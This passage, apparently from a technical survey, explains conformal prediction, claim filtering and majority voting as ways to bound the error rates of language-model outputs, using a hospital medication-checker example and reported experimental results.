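For B = 1, α = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, this is 0.0991. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary example with the worst possible loss and requiring the average loss over all n + 1 examples to be at most α. With 99 examples and a loss of 1 for each miss, it allows nine misses, the same number as with the 90th smallest score.

The loss can also reflect severity, with 1 for a missed overdose and 0.1 for a missed duplicate. The guarantee then limits only the average loss, and an average of 0.01 could mean a missed overdose in one prescription out of 100 or a missed duplicate in one out of ten.

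A checker can also decline to answer and send the prescription to a pharmacist. There are then two error rates to choose from. One counts wrong answers as a share of all prescriptions, and the other counts them as a share of the prescriptions that the checker answered:

P(wrong | answered) = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered).

If the checker answers on 20% of prescriptions and gives a wrong answer on 1% of all prescriptions, then 5% of its answers are wrong. A pharmacist deciding whether to trust an answer on the screen needs the 5% figure. A vendor could advertise the 1% instead, and could reduce it by making the checker answer less often, reaching zero if it never answers.

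The same confusion can arise with prediction sets, because the guarantee limits misses across all sets, not among the sets that contain a single category. Suppose a checker acts alone whenever its set contains a single category, which happens 60% of the time, and the method guarantees at most 10% misses overall. All of those misses could fall among the single-category sets, and then up to 16.7% of the checker's independent decisions would be wrong.

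Conformal risk control can bound the share of all prescriptions that the model answers wrongly, because a stricter confidence cutoff never adds a wrong answer. It cannot directly bound the error rate among answered prescriptions, because a stricter cutoff also removes right answers and may raise that rate. For this case, Angelopoulos and Bates start from a strict cutoff and relax it step by step. At each step, they use the calibration examples that the model would answer to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and they stop at the last cutoff before the bound first exceeds α. This procedure can select a cutoff with a true error rate above α only if the bound for the first such cutoff is at or below α, which has at most a 5% chance of happening at a 95% confidence level.

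The bound depends on the number of answered examples. Showing that at most 1% of answers are wrong takes 299 answered examples with no errors, so a checker that answers 20% of prescriptions needs about 1,500 labelled prescriptions. The engineers also have to choose in advance a starting cutoff that they expect to produce enough answers, because the strictest cutoffs leave too few answered examples to pass any test.

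*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) contains a proof that reaches a bound over accepted outputs by another route. Give each successive part of an answer a score equal to the exact probability that it is correct, given everything before it. If the system accepts only answers whose scores multiply to at least 1 − α, then an accepted answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The word "exact" carries the whole argument. Quach and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were overconfident even when wrong, and with overconfident scores the bound can fail. (A related family of methods deletes doubtful claims from a long answer instead of rejecting it whole, and the next section covers those.)

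### Coverage for each patient

Split conformal prediction gives a *marginal guarantee*, which holds on average over all inputs but not for each input or group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25.

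This problem is worse for the medication checker. At a clinic where one prescription in twenty is faulty, a checker that always returns the single category "no problem" has 95% coverage but misses every error.

*Conditional coverage* means that, for every individual input, the prediction set has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the correct answer. Barber and colleagues describe a theorem, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, showing that any method that guarantees this for numerical answers without further assumptions about the data must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input that does not recur exactly.

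To see why, take one patient's record and imagine two worlds that are identical except that, in the second, the correct answer for this record and others extremely close to it is a very different number. A calibration set would almost certainly contain none of these records, so it would look the same in both worlds, and the method would return the same interval. To be right in both, the interval has to include both numbers. The second number could be anything, so no finite interval is enough. With four categories, the same reasoning forces the method to keep each category with probability at least 1 − α, which it could do by picking categories at random without looking at the record. Text prompts can repeat in principle, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to all of them, but detailed patient records hardly ever repeat.

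Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to coverage of at least 1 − α within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method at error level αδ, because any such subgroup with a miss rate above α would push the overall miss rate above αδ. With this approach, getting 95% coverage in every subgroup of 10% or more means running the method at 99.5% coverage overall. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better, at least for numerical answers and inputs that vary continuously. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes how later work has turned to more modest targets for the same reason.

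Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within groups that the engineer names in advance. The hospital can compute a separate threshold for children, using only the children in the calibration set, and the rank argument then applies within that group. It can also compute a separate threshold for each correct answer. To decide whether "wrong dose" belongs in the set, the checker compares that answer's score with the threshold computed from calibration prescriptions that had a wrong dose. This fixes the checker that always returns "no problem". But each group needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled examples of its own, and examples of rare errors are the hardest to collect.

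A single threshold fails unevenly in practice. When Rubashevskii and colleagues set one threshold for long answers about both inventions and landmarks, coverage was above the target for inventions and below it for landmarks. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, let the threshold vary with features of the prompt, such as its estimated difficulty. In their synthetic tests, with a target error of 10%, the varying threshold kept the error rate near the target from the easiest prompts to the hardest, while a single threshold failed too often on the hard ones. Their guarantee covers averages weighted by the features they chose, so a weakness that those features don't capture, such as one confusing drug name, can still go unnoticed.

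### When the inputs change

The rank argument fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration set. A hospital may open a children's ward. The provider may replace the model, so that old and new scores come from different scoring rules. Later prompts in a conversation depend on earlier ones, which is why Quach and colleagues exclude multi-turn dialogue. An attacker can deliberately choose inputs unlike the calibration set.

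Suppose a threshold misses the correct answer for 5% of adults and 55% of children. If 90% of patients are adults, the overall miss rate is 10%, as intended. If half are children, the miss rate rises to 30%, even though the checker treats every patient as before.

*Reweighting* can correct for this kind of change. Each calibration example gets a weight w, the ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were in the calibration population. In the example, adults get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and children get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The new patient gets a weight in the same way, and each weight is divided by the total to give a share. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration examples' shares, added from the smallest score upward, reach 1 − α. If they never do, the threshold is infinite.

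According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the repair assumes that the hospital knows the ratios and that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If a new guideline changes the right dose of a drug, the old labels are wrong and reweighting them won't help. The repair also assumes that the calibration set contains the kinds of input that are now common. If the set includes no cases involving children, for example, weighting can't make up for their absence.

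Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is (Σw)²/Σw² for weighted examples. For 90 adults and 10 children with the weights above, this is 36, so the coverage from one calibration set varies about as much as it would with 36 unweighted examples. A new child's share of the total weight is 5/105, or 4.8%. For any error level below that, the child's prediction set contains every category, whereas 100 unweighted examples would support error levels down to 1%.

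When the inputs drift in ways that nobody can describe, engineers can give more weight to recent examples. Angelopoulos and Bates quote a theorem for this case. If the weights do not depend on the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is example i's share of the total weight (the new case counts as 1) and εᵢ is the *total variation distance* between example i and the new case, the largest difference in the probability that their two distributions give to any event. In a weather-forecasting example, a sliding window of recent data restored the intended coverage soon after an abrupt change. Angelopoulos and Bates could not calculate a formal bound for it, because there was no way to measure the distances.

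The penalty matters most at the error levels that safety work requires. Suppose every calibration example is at a distance of 0.001 from the new case. At α = 10%, the guaranteed limit on misses rises to 10.2%. At α = 1 in 10,000, it rises to 21 in 10,000, and nearly all of the new limit comes from a change in the inputs that is too small for the hospital to detect with 9,999 calibration examples.

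## Can false claims be filtered out of long answers at a stated error rate?

Prediction sets work well for short answers, but a set of long answers would be several overlapping paragraphs, which few readers want to compare. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed returning one answer with its doubtful claims deleted, a method they call *conformal factuality*. It relies on vaguer answers being easier to get right. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Kentucky" is a less informative answer than the full location, but still true.

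### Deleting claims below a threshold

A model call first splits the answer into short claims that a person could check one at a time. Each claim gets a score, which should be higher for claims more likely to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto had the most success with frequency scores, for which they sampled five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.

To set the threshold, people label every claim in n calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the engineer records the highest score of any false claim, or −1 if there are none. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these numbers, and the program keeps only claims that score above it. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, the rank argument for prediction sets gives

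P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose a doctor orders 1 g of paracetamol six times a day for an adult, and the medication checker writes an alert with five claims. With 99 labelled alerts and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the alerts' 99 numbers. If the threshold is 3, the filter keeps a claim only if it appears in at least four of the five extra samples.

| Claim in the alert | True? | Samples containing it | Result |
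|---|---|---|---|
| The order adds up to 6 g a day | Yes | 5 | Kept |
| The adult maximum is 4 g a day | Yes | 5 | Kept |
| Too much paracetamol can damage the liver | Yes | 4 | Kept |
| The patient also takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol | Yes | 2 | Deleted |
| Ibuprofen is a safe substitute alongside the patient's warfarin | No | 1 | Deleted |

The filter removes the dangerous advice about ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, but it also removes a true warning that the pharmacist needed. The guarantee limits how often a false claim remains, but not how many true claims the filter removes.

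A last model call merges the surviving claims into prose, and the guarantee assumes that this call adds and drops nothing.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For questions from Google searches, the error-free share rose by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, it rose by a similar amount when the filter removed a tenth. Averaged over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, the results were close to the targets, but they varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Each calibration half had 25 answers, too few for any error level below 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

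### Answers with nothing left in them

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it always satisfies the guarantee. The method has to allow empty answers because sometimes every claim in an answer is false. But this also lets a filter meet a strict target by deleting nearly everything.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested filtering on answers from two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered questions using Wikipedia passages that a program retrieved in up to three rounds. The test used three collections of 60 questions each, with half of each collection used for calibration. Without filtering, between 55.6% and 76.0% of answers had full support for every claim. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but left only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers with any content.

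The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini on two of the collections, Natural Questions (real search queries) and TriviaQA (trivia).

| Target | Search queries: non-empty answers | Of those, fully supported | Trivia: non-empty answers | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 74.3% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
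| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On the trivia questions, a stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable. On the search queries, it mostly produced more empty answers, and those that still had content were hardly better at a 95% target than at 80%. The guarantee allows this because it covers all answers, including empty ones. If 5% of all answers may contain a false claim and only 9.7% have any content, then up to 52% of the answers with content could contain a false claim. (The 71.7% is an average of the rates in 100 random splits. Pooling the answers from all the splits gives about 63%.)

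The small calibration sets contributed to the problem. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest recorded number, so one high-scoring false claim can make the filter empty most other answers. A larger calibration set would fix that, but it would not help with false claims that the model repeats in every sample, which get the top score under frequency scoring. If more than a share α of calibration answers contain one, the threshold is the top score and the filter deletes everything. The error level α therefore can't usefully be set below the share of answers that contain such a claim.

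### Distractors, shifted inputs and cheaper scorers

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of tests. They used 601 requests for biographies, 1,050 maths problems and 1,000 search queries, and 13 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. GPT-5 nano labelled the claims and, in many of the experiments, wrote the answers. The model writing the answer always had a reference text with the information it needed, so poor retrieval could not explain the failures.

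Chen and colleagues counted empty answers and also checked whether the remaining text had enough correct information to answer the question. Few true claims survived strict targets with any of their scoring methods. Showing the reference text to the scoring model helped, as did asking it for a number instead of a yes or no and averaging several scores. Asking it to reason step by step did not reliably help.

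They then broke the exchangeability assumption in two ways. One experiment set the threshold using Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labelled GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially at strict levels, and fell most on maths. Some scoring methods stayed on target by deleting many more true claims, but these methods were less robust when Llama 3.2 3B replaced Qwen3-4B. A hospital whose provider replaces the model would therefore need newly labelled answers before it could rely on the guarantee again.

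The other experiment used *distractors*, which are plausible false claims. A model rewrote true claims as false ones, and the experimenters kept only those the model rated as something it might have written. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors. The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply as the number of distractors grew, and on maths it fell quickly even at 10%. A few distractors matter so much because each is another chance for a false claim to pass the filter. If an answer contains two and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, 19% of such answers will end up with a false claim.

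An engineer could try to prepare for this by adding distractors to the calibration set. Chen and colleagues tested this on answers in which distractors had replaced 25% of the true claims. When the calibration set used only 10%, the results fell far below target. Matching the 25% restored the target rate, but many more answers came back empty. In practice nobody knows the right percentage in advance, and guessing too high deletes even more claims.

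*Entailment models* are small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. On the biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the larger language models as a scorer. On maths, the language models kept more true claims. Larger language models were not reliably better scorers than smaller ones. Performance improved with size in the Llama family, but the smallest Qwen3 model sometimes beat the larger ones.

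Chen and colleagues say the entailment model needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. But their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens are 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for the entailment model and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b, a ratio of 29. The ratio rises to about 147 if gpt-oss-20b scores each claim five times, as it did in many of their experiments. At either ratio, an engineer with a trusted reference text should try the entailment model first.

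### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

To even out coverage across topics, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the threshold depend on groups the engineer names in advance, with a guarantee for each group. They also trained the claim scores so that the filter keeps more true claims.

Rubashevskii and colleagues do not use named groups. They train a small neural network to estimate from the prompt how strict the threshold should be, then correct its estimates using separate calibration data. They prove that the usual guarantee holds on average over all prompts, however poor the network is, but have only experimental evidence of improvement for particular topics. In a test on answers from Mistral 7B, the target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims after filtering. A single threshold achieved 73.3% for landmarks and 85.6% for inventions, while the adaptive threshold achieved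 79.0% and 81.0%. Across eight topics, the adaptive threshold reduced the average distance from the target from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9.

Both methods deleted about 82% of the true claims, even at this modest target, so the adaptive version did not save more of them overall. It deleted more claims about landmarks and fewer about inventions than the other method did.

Ye and colleagues' method, which uses prompt-dependent thresholds, returns a set of whole answers rather than filtering the claims within them. It guarantees only that at least one answer in the set is correct, so the others may contain many false claims.

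### Reasoning steps that depend on each other

Deleting claims one by one works poorly for a chain of reasoning, because later steps can rest on an earlier mistake. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to work out how much a new device adds to a weekly electricity bill. The device uses 2 kilowatt-hours a day at $1.50 each, so the correct answer is $21. The model treats the daily consumption as hourly, multiplies by 24, makes another mistake in a later multiplication, and arrives at $1,512. Without the second mistake, its answer would still have been wrong, at $504.

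Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) developed a version of the filter for this problem, called *coherent factuality*. It uses a graph of which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step relies on. In a proof that √2 is irrational, for instance, "p² is even" can stay only if "p² = 2q²" stays. The filter guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining step is correct.

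This makes over-deletion worse, because deleting one early step also removes everything built on it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that the method deletes up to 60% of true claims at error levels below 10%. This is partly due to frequency scores. In one maths problem, the filter deleted all 12 correct steps of the model's solution because they used a technique that the model rarely chose when asked again.

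Hittesdorf and colleagues instead train a score on up to 30 features of each step, such as its position in the graph and its consistency with earlier steps. Training needs smooth functions, so they replace the filter's yes-or-no decisions with gradual ones. They prove that this smooth version approaches the exact filter as its settings approach their limits. After training, they switch back to the exact filter. Its guarantee still applies as long as the examples used to set the final threshold were not used to train the score.

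The evidence that more claims survive is only empirical. On 202 maths problems averaging 7.3 steps each, filtering with the trained score kept an average of 1.76 steps per problem at a 97% target, compared with 0.73 for frequency scores, and coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. Filtering with the trained score also kept 9 of the 12 steps in the problem with the unusual technique. At targets of 98% and 99%, it removed every step.

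Wang and colleagues score the chain of reasoning after each new step and stop the model when the score crosses the threshold. They prove that the chain contains no false step with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the score never improves as the chain gets longer. Adding a large enough penalty for each step always meets this condition, but calculating the required size would mean checking every possible input and chain, so they estimate it from the calibration data. In their maths tests, violations of the condition disappeared once the penalty was large enough, but this doesn't prove that it will hold for new chains. At a 95% target, their method kept between 14% and 22% of the steps, depending on the dataset.

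The program can instead guarantee that it keeps every true step with probability at least 1 − α. At a 95% target, this version removed only 2% to 6% of the steps. It is closer to what a medication checker needs, because it would rarely remove the warning about the cold remedy. Neither version can add a warning that the model left out.

### Who decides which claims are true

Mohri and Hashimoto note that their guarantee holds for any definition of a supported claim, including an automated fact checker's verdicts. If a model judge labels the calibration claims, the guarantee is that at least a share 1 − α of filtered answers would contain no claim the judge would label false. As with any grader error, false claims that the judge accepts add to the error rate. With a 5% error level and a judge that misses a false claim in another 4% of filtered answers, up to 9% of answers could contain a false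 claim.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5 nano's labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of claims and the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is about as good a judge as one person. But a 95% target seems to mean little when people disagree this often about which claims are true. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote each answer also labelled its claims. It could see the reference answer and the retrieved passages, which should have helped it catch some of its mistakes, but it might still have misread a passage the same way when writing and when labelling.

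If the judge is too strict, the guarantee still holds, as it does for Quach and colleagues' sets, but the filter deletes more claims than it needs to. When Rubashevskii and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on 40 claims, they found that GPT-4o had been too strict in most of the cases where they disagreed with it.

Labels can also be consistent but wrong, because a judge working from a reference text checks only whether the text supports a claim. If a package insert gives an outdated maximum dose, the judge will accept that dose, and so will an entailment model that uses the same insert.

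Having experts label claims by hand avoids depending on a model judge, but the work grows quickly as the error level falls. An error level of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 calibration answers. At 7.3 claims per answer, as in Hittesdorf and colleagues' maths problems, experts would have to check about 73,000 claims.

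## How much does voting over repeated samples of one model reduce error?

The filters in the last section scored a claim by asking the model again and counting how often the claim came back. A program can use the same kind of count to choose an answer, without any labelled examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 responses to each question, each with written reasoning, and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single response generated by always choosing the most likely token. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

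Wang and colleagues suggested that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. PaLM is long out of date, but the arithmetic of voting is the same for any model.

### Voting on a single question

Take a yes-or-no question that a fresh call answers correctly with probability q, and let n calls vote, with n odd. The expected share of correct votes is q. If q is above one half, the majority is wrong only when the actual share falls below one half, which is at least q − ½ below what was expected. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n independent 0/1 scores falls t or more below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting t = q − ½ gives

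P(the majority is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(q − ½)²).

The chance of a wrong majority therefore shrinks exponentially as votes are added, but slowly when q is close to one half. At q = 0.6, the bound needs 231 votes to reach 99%. It is also loose. With 17 votes at q = 0.75 it promises 88%, while the exact binomial sum gives 98.8%. For three votes the exact probability is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³,

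which is 97.2% at q = 0.9. (A fourth vote would add nothing, because with ties broken at random, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number below it.)

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply this bound to a panel of model judges, assuming that calls made in fresh contexts are independent. That is reasonable for one fixed question, because each call draws its own random tokens and sees none of the other responses. But their experiments don't test whether real judges behave this way. They used three fixed extraction tasks and synthetic judges, each of which flipped the right verdict with probability 25%, independently of everything else, so voting had to work. A real judge might accept a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and then adding votes would make the panel more likely to accept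 it.

### Questions on which the majority is wrong

When q is below one half, voting favours the wrong answer. Suppose the medication checker decides only whether to raise an alert, and it catches a certain faulty order on 40% of calls. A majority of three calls catches it 35% of the time, and a majority of 21 catches it 17% of the time. The hospital could instead raise an alert if any of three calls does, which would catch this order 78% of the time. But a sound order that triggers a false alert on 10% of calls would then trigger one 27% of the time.

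With two possible answers, endless voting is right on every question where q exceeds one half and wrong where q is lower. Its accuracy is therefore the share of questions with q above one half, plus half the share with q at exactly one half. Average single-call accuracy doesn't determine this result. A model that always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and gets the other 10% wrong has a single-call accuracy of 90%, and so does a model with q = 0.9 on every question. Endless voting leaves the first at 90% and raises the second to 100%.

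With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that as the number of calls grows, the vote goes to whichever answer a single call is most likely to give. A right answer that turns up 30% of the time wins if the wrong answers are scattered enough that each turns up less often, and loses if one of them turns up 35% of the time. Scattered errors help explain how 40 votes could raise UL2, the weakest model that Wang and colleagues tested, from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Voting might also help a medication checker that misidentifies Monomil XL as a different drug each time, but it wouldn't help one that always names the same wrong drug. An alert is a yes-or-no decision, so all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

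In most collections of questions, voting helps on some and hurts on others, so adding votes can raise overall accuracy and then lower it. Suppose a single call is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of questions and 0.3 on the rest, which makes it right 60% of the time overall. A majority of three votes is right 62.4% of the time and a majority of five 63.0%, but accuracy then falls back toward 60% as more votes are added. Chen and colleagues saw such a rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions.

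The reason is in the formula for the change in accuracy on one question when two votes are added to 2j + 1:

C(2j + 1, j + 1) · [q(1 − q)]ʲ⁺¹ · (2q − 1).

The last factor determines whether adding votes raises or lowers accuracy on a given question, and that direction stays the same however many votes are added. The middle factor shrinks with each added vote, but more slowly when q is closer to one half. In the example, accuracy on the easy questions (q = 0.8) rises quickly and soon has little left to gain, while accuracy on the hard ones (q = 0.3) keeps falling for longer because their q is closer to one half.

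In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) works out every shape that the curve of accuracy against number of votes can take for two-answer questions. Five of the examples start at 75% accuracy for a single call. One stays flat, one falls quickly, one rises slowly, one rises and then falls, and one dips and then climbs above its starting point. For some populations of questions, the curve changes direction infinitely often. An engineer who has measured only single-call accuracy therefore doesn't know whether voting will help.

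### Bounds from two graded calls per question

Grading a second call on each question narrows this down considerably. Let μ be the single-call accuracy averaged over all questions. Two calls on the same question share its q, so their scores are correlated across the whole collection even though each call is a fresh draw. The error correlation is

ρ = Var(q) / (μ(1 − μ)).

It is 0 if q is the same for every question, and 1 if the model always or never answers each question correctly.

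The share of correct responses gives an estimate of μ, the average of q. The share of questions with both responses correct gives an estimate of the average of q². Three-vote accuracy is the average of 3q² − 2q³, so only the average of q³ is missing. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, finds the largest and smallest values it can have. With s = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), three-vote accuracy lies between

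μ + s(2μ(1 − ρ) − 1) and μ + s(2μ + 2ρ(1 − μ) − 1).

When μ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, a single call is wrong 10% of the time. The majority of three calls is right with probability between 0.8955 and 0.9405, so it is wrong between 5.95% and 10.45% of the time. Treating the calls as independent with q = 0.9 predicts an accuracy of 0.972, or an error rate of 2.8%.

Both limits are attainable, so they cannot be tightened using the same two numbers alone. At the lower limit, the model answers 82% of the questions correctly every time and has q = 0.45 on the other 18%. At the upper limit, it answers 5% of them incorrectly every time and has q = 0.95 on the rest.

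For μ above one half, three votes are certain to beat one call only if ρ is below 1 − 1/(2μ), or 0.44 at μ = 0.9. Equivalently, graded pairs with exactly one correct response must be more than twice as common as pairs with none. The example fails this test, because 9% of pairs have one correct response and 5.5% have none. Three votes also can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two calls disagree. If two calls disagree on 1% of questions, three votes gain at most half a percentage point.

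We learn much less about longer votes from two calls. For μ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, Liu's formulas allow endless voting to have any accuracy from 81% to 99%. Suppose the model is always right on 81% of questions, always wrong on 1%, and has a q very close to one half on the remaining 18%. Endless voting approaches 99% accuracy if that q is slightly above one half and 81% if it is slightly below. No practical number of graded calls could distinguish the two cases. More generally, grading J calls per question determines the accuracy of votes with up to J calls, but determining the accuracy of longer votes requires an assumption about how q is distributed.

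### What voting gained in tests

Liu tested the bounds on two collections of yes-or-no questions. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5 7B, answered 8,192 examples from each collection five times at each of three temperatures. The table gives five of the 18 combinations of model, collection and temperature. Its last column shows the gain that five votes would bring if q were the same for every question.

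| Task, model and temperature | Single-call accuracy | ρ | Gain from five votes (points) | Gain if q were constant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Qwen, 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | −0.03 | +12.8 |
| QNLI, Llama, 1.0 | 78.1% | 0.56 | +2.03 | +14.5 |
| QNLI, Phi, 2.0 | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.98 | +14.2 |
| QQP, Llama, 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.06 | +11.7 |
| QQP, Llama, 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +2.57 | +8.4 |

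The last row has the largest five-vote gain of all 18 combinations, but that gain is less than a third of what would be expected if errors were independent. In the first row, the first two calls were both wrong on 1,272 examples and disagreed on only 51, so there was almost nothing for voting to correct. From those counts, Liu calculated that three votes could gain at most 0.46 points and five votes at most 0.47, with 95% confidence after allowing for all 18 combinations. All the observed accuracies fell within the calculated ranges, but this is more a check on consistency than an independent test, because the same responses were used for both.

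Liu ran two further tests on fresh examples, with the settings fixed in advance. Using the first two calls, Liu guaranteed that voting over three calls would gain at least 0.70 points in one test and 0.72 in the other. Liu then added a third call on 1,024 examples and measured gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points.

A setting that gains a lot from voting can still score lower than a single call at another setting. The 4.65-point gain, from 76.5% to 81.2%, came from Phi at temperature 2 with the wording of the question varied at random between calls. On the same examples, one call with the plain wording scored 84.3%. In the two Llama rows for QQP, five votes at temperature 2 reach about 62.7%, which is still worse than a single call at temperature 0.2. More randomness gives voting more errors to correct, but the randomness itself causes many of those errors. A hospital should compare settings at the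 number of votes it plans to use.

Voting still reduces error only slightly when a newer model answers maths problems. Qwen3-14B answered 496 GSM8K problems nine times each. Requiring a strict majority of the nine answers reduced the error rate from 8.1% to 7.3%, and taking the most common answer reduced it to about 6.8%. If each answer had had the same 8.1% chance of being wrong on every problem, the error rate of a strict majority would have been about 0.03%.

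All these bounds require each call to generate a new response. In one experiment, Liu simulated a cache that returned each response three times. The first two calls then always agreed, so the calculated range shrank to a single value, which differed from the measured accuracy by up to 0.78 points. An engineer whose provider caches responses would get similarly misleading results.

### A million steps without an error

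*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and one mistake spoils the solution. At an error rate of 0.2% per move, a single pass would contain about 2,100 errors on average.

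The MAKER system gives each call only one move to work out. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position, and the response must contain the next move and the resulting position. Short steps matter because votes count as agreeing only if they match exactly. At a 0.2% error rate per move, a call that handled 1,000 moves would get them all right only 13.5% of the time, so most votes would be useless.

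For each step, the program keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose it has only one rival, so each vote is right with probability q and wrong with probability 1 − q. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is qʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − q)ʲ. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability qʲ(1 − q)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first is (q/(1 − q))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so these are also the overall odds of a right decision:

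P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ).

For a task of S steps with the same q, the chance of no errors is this probability raised to the power S. At a 0.2% error rate over 1,048,575 steps, k = 2 succeeds about 1.5% of the time and k = 3 about 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The cost is low as well, because the average number of votes per step is close to k when errors are rare. (Early stopping with a stated guarantee, for a question whose q is unknown, is a subject of the next section.)

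MAKER also discards responses that are malformed or longer than 750 tokens and samples again. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long response, the model treated a disk as movable although another disk was on top of it, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

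With GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model without extended reasoning, and k = 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This is strong evidence that voting can remove occasional random errors over a very long task, but one success in one attempt supports only a 5% lower bound on the success rate across repeated runs, at 95% confidence. The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it correctly.

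### Steps on which the model favours a wrong answer

The success formula assumes that q is the same at every step, but the run produced evidence that it wasn't. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that if q had been constant, no more than one or two steps should have started with two wrong votes. Many more did when the program accepted long responses, particularly if it also tried to repair malformed ones. Discarding long and malformed responses reduced the excess but had little effect on the average error rate, because few responses were long.

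Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other step. The only legal move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the sample wrong responses, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top of its stack, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two wrong answers competed with the right one. Both contained this illegal move and differed only in where they placed disk 13 in the new list, but the program counted them as different answers, which split the wrong vote. The right answer won, and samples taken after the decision increased its lead.

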